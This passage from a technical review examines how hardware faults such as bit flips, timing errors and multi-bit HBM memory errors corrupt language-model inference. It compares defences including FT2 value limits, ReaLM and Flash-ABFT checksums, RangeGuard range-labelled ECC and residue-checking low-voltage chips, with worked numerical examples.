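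Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, tolerate weight faults better than ordinary models. In a multiple-choice science test, a weight fault while the model was processing the prompt lowered the ordinary Phi model's score by 1.38 percentage points and the mixture-of-experts version's score by 0.66. Many faults in the mixture-of-experts version hit weights it was not using.

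### Fluent but false answers

A soft error can make a language model write a wrong answer that still reads coherently. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in the weights of models that solved competition maths problems or wrote programs. They sorted the wrong answers into four types: meaningless tokens, switches between languages, coherent text with faulty logic, and answers that stopped too early.

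At low bit error rates, most wrong answers were coherent but illogical. In maths, the other types of wrong answer appeared gradually as the rate rose. In programming, illogical answers remained the most common type up to a rate of 10⁻⁹, above which every wrong answer was a string of meaningless tokens. A reader can recognise meaningless tokens immediately, but may not notice a flawed derivation.

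The evidence is weakest at the lowest rates. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits, so a rate of 10⁻¹² gives an average of 0.13 flips, and most trials contain none. Many of the logical errors at that rate may therefore be mistakes the model would have made anyway. At 10⁻¹⁰, the average is about 13 flips, so hardware faults are a much more plausible cause.

### FT2: limits taken from the prompt

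Ranger sets its limits by profiling a sample of the training data, but engineers often have no access to a language model's training data, and profiling is slow. In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) needed between 4.7 and 217.5 hours to profile on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, depending on the model and task. Limits borrowed from other datasets worked badly. With them, OPT-6.7B got 1.09% to 1.81% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong, even when there were no faults. Without protection, a single bit flip typically caused a wrong answer only 0.92% to 3.03% of the time. Since such faults are rare, the borrowed limits could do more harm than the faults they were meant to stop.

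FT2 instead sets new limits for each request:

1. While the model reads the prompt and generates the first token, FT2 records the lowest and highest value in each protected layer. It has no limits yet, so it only replaces NaNs with zero.
2. It doubles the recorded limits.
3. For every later token, it caps out-of-range values at the nearest limit and replaces NaNs with zero.

Limits taken from the prompt can be too low, because the prompt is a small sample and later tokens can produce larger correct values. In Qwen2-7B, unscaled limits caused more wrong answers than no protection. Multiplying the limits by 1.25 solved most of the problem, and factors up to 2.5 worked about equally well.

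Checking every layer could nearly double the overhead, so FT2 protects only some of them. A layer needs limits if its output reaches the next matrix multiplication without first passing through an activation function or the scaling step in attention, either of which can shrink an error. Under this rule, FT2 protects V, O and FC2 in OPT models, and V, O, Up and Down in Llama models. Sun and colleagues checked the rule on GPT-J by removing the limits from one layer at a time. The SDC rate was 0.29% to 0.38% when Q, K or FC1 was unprotected, and 0.75% to 1.82% when V, O or FC2 was.

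Q, K and FC1 are also less critical because many of their values lie between 1 and 2 in magnitude, where a flip in the top exponent bit usually produces a NaN. FT2 can replace that NaN with zero in a later layer, and the residual connection still supplies the earlier information. But FT2 has to limit very large finite values close to where they arise.

### What FT2 achieved

Sun and colleagues tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.6 billion parameters on two question-answering datasets, and two of the models on maths problems. Each run had one fault in the output of a linear layer: one flip in any bit, two bit flips, or one flip in an exponent bit. They counted a changed answer as an SDC only if its meaning was wrong.

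| Method | Where it limits values | Average SDC rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger | Activation functions | 2.83% |
| Global Clipper | V and O | 2.61% |
| MaxiMals | O, and FC2 or Down | 0.81% |
| FT2 | V and O, plus FC2 or both Up and Down | 0.25% |
| FT2 with limits profiled in advance | Same layers | 0.20% |

FT2 reduced the SDC rate by 92.92% on average, leaving about 7% of the SDCs. This implies an unprotected rate of roughly 3.5%, so Ranger left about 80% of the SDCs, compared with 2.9% in its original tests on image classifiers. The main reason is probably that language models have few activation functions relative to their matrix multiplications, and many errors never pass through an activation function. Sun and colleagues had to reimplement the rival methods, so the comparison depends partly on how closely their versions match the originals.

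FT2 increased running time by 3.42% on average and 8.91% at most. It needed no more than 512 bytes of extra memory, because it stores only two numbers per protected layer.

The method applies no value limits while the model generates the first token. Sun and colleagues consider this acceptable because generating that token took less than 9% of the running time. When they confined faults to this stage in OPT-6.7B and removed only NaNs, the SDC rate stayed below 0.5%. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found the first token especially vulnerable to faults. On BoolQ, a computation fault during its generation lowered average accuracy from 83.71% to 79.47%.

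Both results can be right, because the first token is the whole answer in a multiple-choice test but may be a word like "the" in a longer answer. For short answers, Huang and colleagues propose generating the first token twice and starting again if the two copies differ. This detected 82.20% of the harmful faults and delayed the first token by 3.37%. It misses some faults that corrupt the KV cache, because both copies read the same cache. An engineer could add this check to FT2, but neither group tested the combination.

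FT2's result has limits similar to Ranger's. Sun and colleagues assume that ECC protects registers, caches and main memory, so the 7% applies only to computation faults. They injected faults only inside the blocks, not in the vulnerable final layer, and each fault corrupted a single value instead of a row or a tile.

### Whether naturally large activations weaken the limits

Language models produce a few very large activations even without faults. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) traces them to a small set of positions in the hidden state, mostly at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. FT2 encounters these tokens while the model processes the prompt, so its limits have to allow for their large activations. In one Down layer of Vicuna-7B, most values were close to zero but a few were in the thousands.

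This is why FT2 caps values instead of setting them to zero. Zeroing worked better than capping in many image classifiers, but in a language model, an out-of-range value may be a correct one that falls outside the range seen while processing the prompt. Replacing a correct value of several thousand with zero would do far more damage than capping it.

Wide limits also let more errors through. Flipping the top exponent bit of a small FP16 number multiplies it by 65,536. With a limit of 4,000, the result would stay within range for any original value below about 0.06, even though it could be in the thousands. With a limit of 10, the original value would have to be below about 0.00015.

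On average, the loss seems small. FT2 still removed about 93% of SDCs, and changing the scaling factor from 1.25 to 2.5 made little difference. Each layer has its own limits, so a few layers with enormous values do not widen the limits for the rest. The experiments do not compare layers with and without these values, so it is unclear how many of the remaining SDCs occurred because wide limits let faulty values through. Since the large values stay in fixed positions, separate limits for those positions might help, much as FitAct gives each neuron its own threshold.

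Large activations also make some weight faults worse. If a flip changes a weight by Δw, the error in the output is x × Δw, where *x* is the activation that the weight multiplies. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested the small model OPT-125M with random weight flips at a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. In most of the 100 trials the model stayed close to normal, but in five it failed badly. In representative failures, the harmful flips affected weights that multiplied one activation of about 6, while its neighbours were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2. The same change to a weight therefore caused at least 30 times as much output error at that activation as at most of its neighbours.

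These results may not carry over predictably to larger models. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's size may be a poor guide to how large its activations become, so engineers would need to measure each model.

### ReaLM: recomputing only after harmful errors

A checksum can detect errors that leave values within the normal range, which value limits miss, but correcting all of them wastes computation if the model would have tolerated most of them. ReaLM is a hardware design meant to recompute only when an error matters. Its main purpose is to save energy by running a chip at a lower voltage, where signals sometimes arrive too late and the circuits record wrong values. Like particle strikes, these timing errors corrupt a calculation without damaging the chip, but they are far more frequent.

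To find out what a model tolerates, Xie and colleagues injected errors into the 32-bit results of matrix multiplications with 8-bit inputs. In one experiment they held the total error constant and varied how it was divided:

total error = number of errors × size of each error

Most components, including Q, K and V, tolerated a few large errors or many small ones, but not a moderate number of medium-sized ones. The sensitive components (O, FC2 and Down) tolerated only small errors, even many of them, because a few large ones were enough to distort the normalisation that followed.

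FT2 treats V as critical, while ReaLM treats it as resilient, probably because their models use different number formats. ReaLM's models convert the result of V back to 8 bits before the next multiplication, which caps any enormous value. FT2's models keep the result in FP16, which has no such cap.

ReaLM compares the actual and expected checksums of every column in a result and adds up the differences to estimate the total error, *D*. Tests on each component supply three constants, *a*, *b* and a maximum count. The hardware ignores any column whose error is smaller than a threshold *t*:

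log₂ t = b − (a − 1) log₂ D

It then counts the remaining columns and, if there are too many, recomputes the multiplication at normal voltage. The constant *a* is greater than 1, so the threshold falls as the total error grows.

In an invented example, *a* is 1.5, *b* is 23 and the hardware allows two large column errors. If the total error is 2²⁰ (1,048,576), the threshold is 2¹³ (8,192).

| Columns with errors | Error in each column | Columns above the threshold | Action |
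|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1 | Continue |
| 16 | 65,536 | 16 | Recompute |
| 256 | 4,096 | 0 | Continue |

An ordinary checksum would trigger recomputation in all three cases. For a sensitive component, the allowed count is zero, so ReaLM would also recompute in the first case.

### What ReaLM saves

Xie and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With errors in the K layers of OPT-1.3B at 0.72 volts, perplexity rose by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with ReaLM, about 1.6% as much. The 0.29 figure mostly reflects their choice to tune ReaLM's constants to allow an increase of 0.3.

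ReaLM used 23.11% less energy for these layers than earlier methods. Across all components, the saving ranged from 2.40% to 35.83% and was smallest in O, FC2 and Down, where few errors are safe to ignore. The extra circuits increased area by 1.42% to 1.43% and power by about 1.8%.

Most of this saving would disappear on a chip at normal voltage that suffers only occasional soft errors. If a particle causes one error in months of operation, repeating one matrix multiplication uses almost no extra energy, so the system can repeat it whenever an ordinary checksum finds an error. ReaLM's measurements are still useful for deciding which layers need checksums.

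Huang and colleagues tested that idea by assuming checksums on only the O and Down layers and their equivalents. These checksums covered less than a third of the matrix-multiplication work and prevented 80.04% to 90.31% of the accuracy loss from faults. They estimated the overhead from operation counts and did not measure running time, which also depends on how often the checksums read memory.

When a language model generates text for one user at a time, the chip produces each new token by multiplying matrices by single vectors, often in separate circuits that ReaLM does not check. Processing several requests together turns these operations into matrix multiplications, which ReaLM can check.

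Like Sun and colleagues, Xie and colleagues assume that ECC handles memory faults. They also rule out fault-aware fine-tuning for error recovery because retraining a language model takes too much computation. Some researchers have nevertheless trained language models for unreliable hardware.

### One check for a whole attention layer

Ordinary checksums cover each matrix multiplication in attention separately and leave out the softmax between them. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) presents Flash-ABFT, which replaces these checks with a single check at the end. It extends each token's value vector with the sum of the vector's elements and processes this sum along with them.

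For example, suppose two tokens have the values (1, 3) and (5, 7), with attention weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The output is (4, 6), whose entries add up to 10. The entries of the two value vectors add up to 4 and 12, respectively, and 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 12 is also 10. If a fault changed the output to (4, 70), its entries would add up to 74, which no longer matches.

The checking circuits add at most 5.3% to the chip area and less than 1.9% to the energy used for attention, excluding memory. In 10,000 simulated faults for each of four models, the check detected 96.94% to 98.87%. Another 0.62% to 2.66% were false alarms caused by faults in the checking circuits, and 0.3% to 0.51% went undetected. Titopoulos and colleagues did not measure how many of these faults would have changed a model's answer.

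The detection rate is hard to reconcile with the published algorithm, which uses the same attention weights for the output and the checksum. If a fault changed both weights in the example to 0.5, the output would be (3, 5) and both sums would be 8, so the check would pass even though the output was wrong. As published, the method therefore seems able to detect faults in the weighted averaging, but not in the queries, scores or softmax that produce the weights. Calculating the weights separately would allow it to detect those faults too, but would require more computation.

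### What limits and checksums each miss

Value limits detect large numbers from any source, while checksums detect inconsistent results of any size. The table applies to limits like FT2's and ordinary checksums on matrix multiplications.

| Fault | Value limits | Checksums |
|---|---|---|
| Enormous error in a multiplication | Reduce it to the limit | Detect it, so the chip can recompute |
| Error of ordinary size in a multiplication | Miss it | Detect it if it exceeds rounding error |
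| Error in softmax or normalisation | Catch it only if a protected layer goes out of range | Miss it |
| Weight already corrupt in memory | Reduce any out-of-range result | Miss it if the checksum uses the same weight |
| NaN | Replace it with zero | May miss it without a separate test |
| Illegal memory address | Cannot prevent the crash | Cannot prevent the crash |

A checksum may miss a NaN because any test of whether a NaN exceeds a number returns false. Titopoulos and colleagues list such invalid numbers among the reasons faults went unnoticed. Errors in the same column can also cancel out, for example if one result is 64 too high and another 64 too low.

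Rounding also complicates checksums in floating-point models, because two correct ways of adding the same numbers can give slightly different totals. The check must tolerate this difference, and coarser formats need a wider tolerance. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that the checksum method it tested cannot work in formats like BF16, where the method's mathematical assumptions do not hold. ReaLM avoids the problem by using integers, and Flash-ABFT accumulates its checksums in 64-bit numbers.

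Both defences can miss an address error if the program reads or writes plausible numbers in the wrong place. Chai and colleagues traced 11% of SDCs to address errors. If FT2 removed 93% of the numerical errors and none of the address errors, about 17% of SDCs would remain instead of 7%. This estimate is rough because Chai and colleagues counted any change in the text as an SDC.

The two methods should therefore add little to each other for large errors inside matrix multiplications, where a checksum with recomputation already restores the right value. Limits would add more against corrupt weights, NaNs and faults between the multiplications. *FT-Transformer* (2025) combines them in one attention program, using checksums for the matrix multiplications and value limits for selected neurons. It reports an average overhead of 13.9% and runs up to 7.56 times as fast as traditional methods that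 protect each operation separately. Those figures don't measure how many errors each defence removes. None of the experiments described here compares the same language model with neither defence, each one alone and both, so the residual fraction for the pair is unknown.

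## RangeGuard: checking value ranges in the memory's error-correcting code

Ranger, FT2 and ReaLM rely on ECC to correct memory faults, but ECC can't correct a fault that corrupts too many bits. RangeGuard, by Ko and colleagues, moves range restriction into the memory system to handle these faults. It uses the existing check bits to protect the approximate size of each number instead of its exact bits.

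### Faults too wide for the check bits

GPUs that run large models keep their weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips, called dies, connected by vertical wires. HBM3, a recent generation, has a code inside the dies that can correct any errors within one aligned group of 16 bits. But a single driver circuit typically serves 32 data bits in each access. The driver runs at a raised voltage, which makes it wear faster, and if it fails it can corrupt all 32 bits. The code cannot repair this damage, so the error reaches the GPU.

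The GPU's 16 check bits per 256 data bits cannot repair it either. Reed–Solomon codes suit clustered errors because they treat a group of bits as one symbol and repair the whole symbol however many of its bits are wrong. Such a code needs two check symbols for each wrong symbol, because it must find both the error's location and the correct value. Repairing a 32-bit symbol would therefore take 64 check bits, four times as many as the GPU has.

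SEC-DED, the usual code, can at least detect most of these faults. Its 16 check bits can produce 65,536 mismatch patterns, and 272 of them match those of a single flipped bit. If wide faults produce patterns at random, SEC-DED miscorrects about 0.4% of them and reports the rest as uncorrectable, which normally stops the program.

A worn-out driver is a permanent fault, but soft errors can also corrupt several bits at once. In *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* (2021), NVIDIA researchers exposed HBM2, the previous generation, to a neutron beam and found clusters of wrong bits that followed the memory's internal structure. RangeGuard checks the data on every read, so it works the same way whatever caused the error.

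### How often high-bandwidth memory fails

Ko and colleagues argue that HBM is far less reliable than ordinary server memory. They compare an average of 35 errors per die per month in HBM2 with 0.07 per device per month in DDR4, a 500-fold gap. They note that the platforms and workloads differed.

The HBM2 figure comes from *Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which uses logs collected from over 60,000 HBM2 stacks between March 2021 and June 2023. The logs contain 466 million correctable errors, all in 808 stacks, or about 1.3% of the total. A permanently faulty cell can produce an error each time the GPU reads it, so the average mostly reflects a few broken stacks. The logs contain only 3,334 uncorrectable errors that needed immediate action, in 229 stacks.

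Heat is one suspected cause. Wu and colleagues found more errors in the lower dies, where they think heat escapes less easily. But *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) found no strong correlation between errors and temperature, power or GPU utilisation.

HBM3 is more reliable, but large training runs use so much of it that failures are still frequent. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training. Ko and colleagues attribute 72 of them to uncorrectable HBM3 errors, or one every 18 hours across 16,384 GPUs. At that rate, a single GPU would have such an error about every 34 years.

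*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Meta training job with about 32,000 GPUs. HBM3 memory caused 155 unexpected interruptions, or 22.9% of the total, more than any other component. This result is not directly comparable with Cui and colleagues' finding that memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU. Their finding came mainly from older GPUs and was based on logged errors, whereas Meta counted interruptions to training. Meta had also reduced failures in the GPUs' computing hardware, previously the leading cause of interruptions.

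### The error rates at which Llama and ResNet fail

To measure the damage from errors in unprotected memory, Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights and activations of three BF16 models, running 100 trials at each bit error rate. ResNet-50 classified ImageNet photographs, and two Llama models answered science questions with four answer choices.

| Model | Accuracy starts to suffer | Most or all trials fail |
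|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ |

At an error rate of 10⁻⁹, ResNet-50's accuracy was essentially unchanged, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell to the level of random guessing in every trial. Ko and colleagues suggest that language models are more fragile because attention and residual connections spread and preserve a bad value.

Model size may explain much of the difference. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so a rate of 10⁻⁷ flips the top exponent bit of two or three of them on average. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion, so a rate of 10⁻⁹ flips the top exponent bit of about eight. Both models therefore fail when a handful of weights become enormous. This calculation leaves out flips in activations, which are also far more numerous in language models.

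Failure rates also depend heavily on where the faults occur. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including ResNet-50 and Llama-3 8B. Quality stayed within 1% of normal when one in every 10,000 values had a random bit flip, a bit error rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁶ for 16-bit numbers. That is tens of thousands of times the rate at which Ko and colleagues saw Llama-3.1-8B degrade. But Mubarik and colleagues injected faults mainly into attention scores, which softmax then limits, and into layer outputs. Their design keeps full ECC on the weights.

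### Writing and reading with range labels

RangeGuard divides all possible values into a few ranges and gives each range a label. When the GPU writes a block of data:

1. The memory controller looks up the range of each value and notes its label.
2. A Reed–Solomon code computes 16 check bits from the labels.
3. The controller discards the labels and stores the original values with the check bits.

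When the GPU reads the block:

1. The controller works out the labels again from the values it has fetched.
2. The Reed–Solomon decoder uses the check bits to find and correct any wrong labels.
3. The controller replaces each value whose label was wrong with a fixed representative of its original range. It passes on all other values unchanged.

The labels need no storage of their own, and because they are short, the check bits can protect them strongly. Correcting one wrong 4-bit label takes 8 check bits, while correcting the 32-bit value it describes would take 64.

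Ko and colleagues give this example of a table with four ranges. The label numbers are added here for illustration.

| Label | Size of the value | Exponent | Representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 2 | 0 to 127 | 0.5 |
| 1 | From 2 up to 4 | 128 | 2 |
| 2 | From 4 up to 8 | 129 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 or more | 130 to 255 | 8 |

Suppose a block holds eight values with the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0. A simplified code could store two check numbers: the sum of the labels, which is 3, and the sum of each label multiplied by its position, which is 2 + 12 = 14. A fault then flips the top exponent bit of the fifth value, turning 0.5 into 2¹²⁷ and changing its label from 0 to 3. The two sums become 6 and 29, which are 3 and 15 too high. Dividing 15 by 3 gives 5, the position of the wrong label, and subtracting 3 from that label restores it to 0. The controller then replaces 2¹²⁷ with 0.5. A real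 Reed–Solomon code works similarly, but uses arithmetic in which the check symbols never grow larger than the data symbols.

The repair is exact in this case only because the original value happened to equal the representative.

| Original | Value after the fault | Label before and after | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2¹²⁷ | 0, 3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | NaN | 0, 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | About 7 × 10³⁶ | 0, 3 | 0.5 |
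| 3 | 6 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 6 | About 2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 2, 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | About 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0, 0 | About 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |

When the fault turns 1.5 into a NaN, RangeGuard also returns 0.5, which removes the NaN but leaves an error of 1. In the last row, the fault shrinks the value without changing its label, so RangeGuard does nothing. This table uses only the exponent, so RangeGuard also misses flips in the mantissa and the sign. The paper does not specify the sign of the replacement when a wide fault has also corrupted the sign bit.

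Results from Mubarik and colleagues suggest that approximate repair is often good enough. They flipped one chosen bit in 1% of the targeted FP16 values in Llama-3 8B. The model's perplexity rose only from 6.64 to 7.01 when the flips changed values by a factor of 4, but it rose to 98.6 when they changed values by a factor of 16.

By that standard, the four-range table is crude for small numbers. It returns a weight of 0.02 as 0.5, which is 25 times its true value, while setting the weight to zero would leave an error of only 0.02. The table also handles very large numbers poorly. Language models naturally produce some activations of several thousand, and it would return one of these as 8. Ko and colleagues built the table for normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 4, so that it would cover most values in a language model. Accuracy under faults fell sharply when they chose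 a standard deviation that was much too small or too large, but building a separate table for each group of weights or activations brought little benefit over one shared table with 16 ranges.

### Correcting one symbol or two

A 256-bit block contains eight 32-bit regions, each with two BF16 values. RangeGuard packs the labels of both values into one symbol, so a failed driver that corrupts a whole region damages only one symbol. Ko and colleagues propose two ways to use the 16 check bits.

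| | Single-symbol design | Double-symbol design |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each symbol | 8 bits | 4 bits |
| Check symbols | 2 | 4 |
| Ranges for each BF16 value | 16 | 4 |
| Regions it can repair in a block | 1 | 2 |

The single-symbol design has more ranges, so its repairs are more accurate. The double-symbol design can repair 64 corrupted bits at once but has to use coarser ranges.

The second repair is useful only if two harmful faults land in the same block. With the mix of faults that Ko and colleagues used, a bit error rate of 10⁻⁷ would put about 1,200 faults in the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. If these faults were independent, the chance that any two shared a block would be about 1 in 700. Real faults cluster, which makes such overlaps more likely. Gu, Gu and colleagues studied over 80,000 HBM devices used for training large models and found that errors came in bursts and tended to occur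 in the same memory bank.

### How RangeGuard compares with other codes

Ko and colleagues first simulated a billion faults of each type and recorded how often each scheme could correct the block. The ordinary ECC in this comparison combines HBM3's internal code with a checksum at the GPU that only detects errors. This ECC makes exact corrections, while RangeGuard makes approximate ones.

| Faults in one block | Ordinary ECC | Single-symbol RangeGuard | Double-symbol RangeGuard |
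|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Up to 16 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Up to 32 bits | 0.003% | 100% | 100% |
| Two separate single bits | 4.9% | 94.5% | 100% |
| One bit and up to 32 bits | 0% | 75.1% | 100% |

RangeGuard therefore has no advantage against the narrowest faults, for which ordinary ECC restores the exact value. The single-symbol design handles most pairs of single-bit faults because it only needs to correct flips that change a label.

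Both RangeGuard designs reportedly detected 99.998% of faults that corrupted an entire block, which is hard to reconcile with how the codes work. In the double-symbol design, 15,030 of the 65,536 possible patterns of mismatches indicate one or two wrong symbols. By the same reasoning that gives SEC-DED a miscorrection rate of 0.4%, this design should wrongly "correct" about 23% of such faults, and the single-symbol design about 4%. The reported rate of undetected errors, 0.002%, is close to the chance that all the checks happen to match, so the simulation may have counted only those cases as undetected.

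For the accuracy tests, Ko and colleagues used a mix of faults based on field data from DDR5 memory. Faults up to 32 bits wide accounted for 79% of the flipped bits. Without protection, all three models began to fail at about the same bit error rates as before. With RangeGuard, ResNet-50 and Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to their normal accuracy up to a bit error rate of 10⁻⁷, and Llama-3.2-1B up to 10⁻⁶. The single-symbol design worked better for ResNet-50 and Llama-3.2-1B. The double-symbol design worked better for Llama-3.1-8B, which is the largest of the three and so the most likely to have two faults in one block.

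Two earlier schemes did little better than no protection. Weight Nulling stores a parity bit in each weight and sets the weight to zero if the parity is wrong, but it misses any even number of flips. Value-Aware Parity Insertion (VAPI) stores check bits in rarely used bits of the weights and can correct two flips in every 64 bits.

The test put VAPI at a disadvantage because VAPI detected over 99.99% of the 32-bit faults, but the model kept running on corrupted data whenever a scheme detected an error it could not correct. A real system would normally stop. It could also set the affected block to zero, which SEC-DED's error detection would already allow. Zeroing worked well against weight faults in the image classifiers that Geissler and colleagues tested. Ko and colleagues did not test detection combined with zeroing, so it is unclear how much of RangeGuard's advantage comes from storing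 the original range.

The error rates in these tests are also far above those of healthy memory. A 32-bit fault flips 16 bits on average, which is a bit error rate of only 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ in a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. At the rate of Meta's interruptions, a GPU would go decades between such faults. On current hardware, RangeGuard would therefore mainly reduce interruptions, rather than improve accuracy at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁷. However, the interruptions that motivate the design occurred during training, and Ko and colleagues tested only finished models. During training, an approximate weight could affect later updates, although the system could use ordinary ECC for data that must be exact.

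### Hardware cost and exact alternatives

RangeGuard uses no extra memory because its check bits replace those of the ordinary code. The controller uses unused bits in the memory address to select which range table to apply, or to select SEC-DED instead. The SEC-DED option matters for program code and integer indices, which cannot tolerate approximate repair.

One encoder and decoder for the larger, single-symbol design take about 87,600 transistors. A hundred copies would use less than 0.005% of the transistors in a 208-billion-transistor GPU. Checking adds one clock cycle to each read, which slowed a simulated GPU by 0.008% on average and by less than 0.05% in the worst case. The simulation ran 11 programs from general computing benchmarks, not neural networks.

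Exact codes can also improve on SEC-DED using the same 16 check bits. The NVIDIA researchers behind the neutron-beam tests designed several such codes for the error patterns they observed. These cut the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude and uncorrectable errors by a factor of up to 7.87. Ko and colleagues did not compare RangeGuard with these codes, even though these are the closest alternatives to it for protecting against soft errors.

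RangeGuard tolerates very high error rates, which could matter more if manufacturers sold cheaper, less reliable memory. HBM costs five to ten times as much per gigabyte as ordinary memory. *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier* (Xie, Ul Haq and colleagues, 2025) proposes lowering the price by removing the error-correcting code inside the dies. The memory controller would then have to handle all the errors.

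*REACH* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a system could correct errors exactly. A longer code shares its check bits across more data, so it can use them wherever errors occur. At a bit error rate of 10⁻³ and with roughly the same proportion of check bits, a code covering 32 bytes fails about three times in 1,000, and one covering 2,048 bytes about three times in 100 trillion. REACH corrects most errors with a short code and uses the long one only when that fails. It gives much stronger protection than RangeGuard, but it leaves only 71 of every 95 gigabytes for data and requires changes to the memory itself. Writing 32 bytes also moves 10 to 18 times as much data. This is tolerable when language models generate text, because they read far more than they write.

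### How range labels differ from clipped activations

Clipping misses a change from 3 to 6, or from 6 to almost zero, if both values are within the limits for that layer or neuron. RangeGuard can catch both changes because its check bits depend on the range of the value the GPU originally wrote. It also repairs weights before the network uses them, whereas clipping acts only after a corrupt weight has affected a layer's output.

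RangeGuard cannot detect faults in computation. If a multiplication goes wrong and the GPU writes 10³⁸ to memory, the controller computes the check bits from 10³⁸ and finds no error when it reads the number back. RangeGuard never checks results that stay in the GPU's registers. Clipping can catch enormous values produced by computation faults, so the two defences should cover largely different faults.

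Ko and colleagues cite Ranger as earlier work but do not test RangeGuard with activation clipping. In a test with only memory faults, clipping would probably add little as long as RangeGuard could correct the labels, because the representatives are all ordinary numbers. Clipping could help when faults affect too many regions for the code to correct and the program continues with the corrupted block, as it did in the accuracy tests after uncorrectable errors.

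## Language models trained for hardware that drops its own errors

RangeGuard replaces a corrupt value with a rough substitute, so its circuits must estimate the original value. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) propose a chip that detects errors but doesn't correct them. The chip discards the affected products, and the language model learns during training to work without them.

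The aim is to save energy. Switching a logic gate takes energy proportional to the square of the voltage, so a chip at half the voltage would use about a quarter of the energy. But, as with ReaLM, its gates would make frequent mistakes. McCourt and colleagues call the chip a Low Energy Neural Network Accelerator (LENNA) and describe its circuits in a separate paper, submitted for publication. Here they simulate its effect on language models.

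### How the chip detects and drops an error

To compute each dot product in a matrix multiplication, the chip multiplies pairs of numbers and adds each product to a running total. In a LENNA, each input also carries a residue, which is its remainder after division by a small number. The remainder of a sum or product depends only on the remainders of the numbers that went into it, so a small extra circuit can calculate what the total's remainder should be. After every four multiply-adds, the chip compares this with the total's actual remainder. If the two differ, it discards those four products and continues from the total it had before them.

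Suppose a dot product has eight terms, its inputs are all below 7, and the residues are remainders after division by 7. Each input then equals its residue.

| Step | Products | Running total | Its remainder | Expected remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four terms | 3×2, 1×5, 4×1, 2×4 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Last four terms, no fault | 5×1, 2×4, 1×6, 3×2 | 48 | 6 | 6 |
| Last four terms, with a flipped bit | The same | 1,072 | 1 | 6 |

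The flipped bit adds 1,024 to the total. The remainders no longer match, so the chip drops the last four products and returns 23. That is 25 too low, but without the check the result would have been 1,024 too high. A flip that added 1,048,576 would also fail the check, and the chip would again return 23. Whatever the size of the original error, the model loses only the contribution of four products, as if four of its weights had briefly been zero.

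Residues suit matrix multiplication because it uses only addition and multiplication. Division and comparison are much harder on residues, as *A Reconfigurable and Representation-Adaptive ISA-Based Architecture for Efficient DNN Acceleration* (2026) explains. McCourt and colleagues therefore assume that separate, fault-free hardware handles softmax, normalisation, activation functions and the embedding and output layers. In large models, matrix multiplications make up more than 99% of the arithmetic, so most of the potential energy saving remains.

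### Why detection costs less than correction

The number of one-bit adders in a circuit that multiplies and adds N-bit numbers is roughly proportional to N², so a 3-bit residue circuit is about a sixteenth the size of a 12-bit one. This fits McCourt and colleagues' estimate that the residue adds only a few percent. The comparison after every four steps needs only a few more small adders.

Correcting the error would take much more work, because one residue is not enough to identify which bit flipped. In the example, the error of 1,024 raises the remainder by 2 (from 6 past 7 to 1), but an error of 2, 16 or 128 would have had the same effect. *A blueprint for precise and fault-tolerant analog neural networks* (Demirkiran, Nair and colleagues, 2023) describes how additional residues can remove the ambiguity. A code with *k* spare residues can detect up to *k* wrong ones but correct only half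 as many. A simple decoder rebuilds the full number from every possible group of residues and compares the results. If four residues represent the number and two are spare, there are 15 groups of four to check. McCourt and colleagues expect full correction to take more work than the multiply-adds themselves.

Recomputing after each error is also impractical at these error rates. In *ThUnderVolt*, Zhang, Ghodsi and colleagues (2018) considered a chip with an array of about 65,000 multiply-add units working in lockstep. If each unit makes an error once in 100,000 clock cycles, at least one makes an error in about half of all cycles. Pausing the whole array to recompute each time would cancel the energy saving.

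### What dropping errors achieves without special training

The same study tested a similar way of dropping products in ordinarily trained networks. When one unit's result arrived late, the chip finished the calculation during the next unit's turn and skipped that unit's product. On tasks including digit, speech and image recognition, the networks tolerated timing errors in more than 10% of multiply-adds. When the chip let the errors through, accuracy fell sharply at error rates as low as 0.1%. Dropping products cut energy use by 34% to 57% with less than a 1% loss of accuracy.

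Timing errors do so much damage because they often affect high-order bits, whose signals have the longest paths through the circuit. *CREATE* (2026) found the same pattern in a simulated 8-bit multiplier. In one of the 2018 tests, only 0.01% of multiply-adds were wrong, but the typical error in a layer's activations was 33.9 times the average activation.

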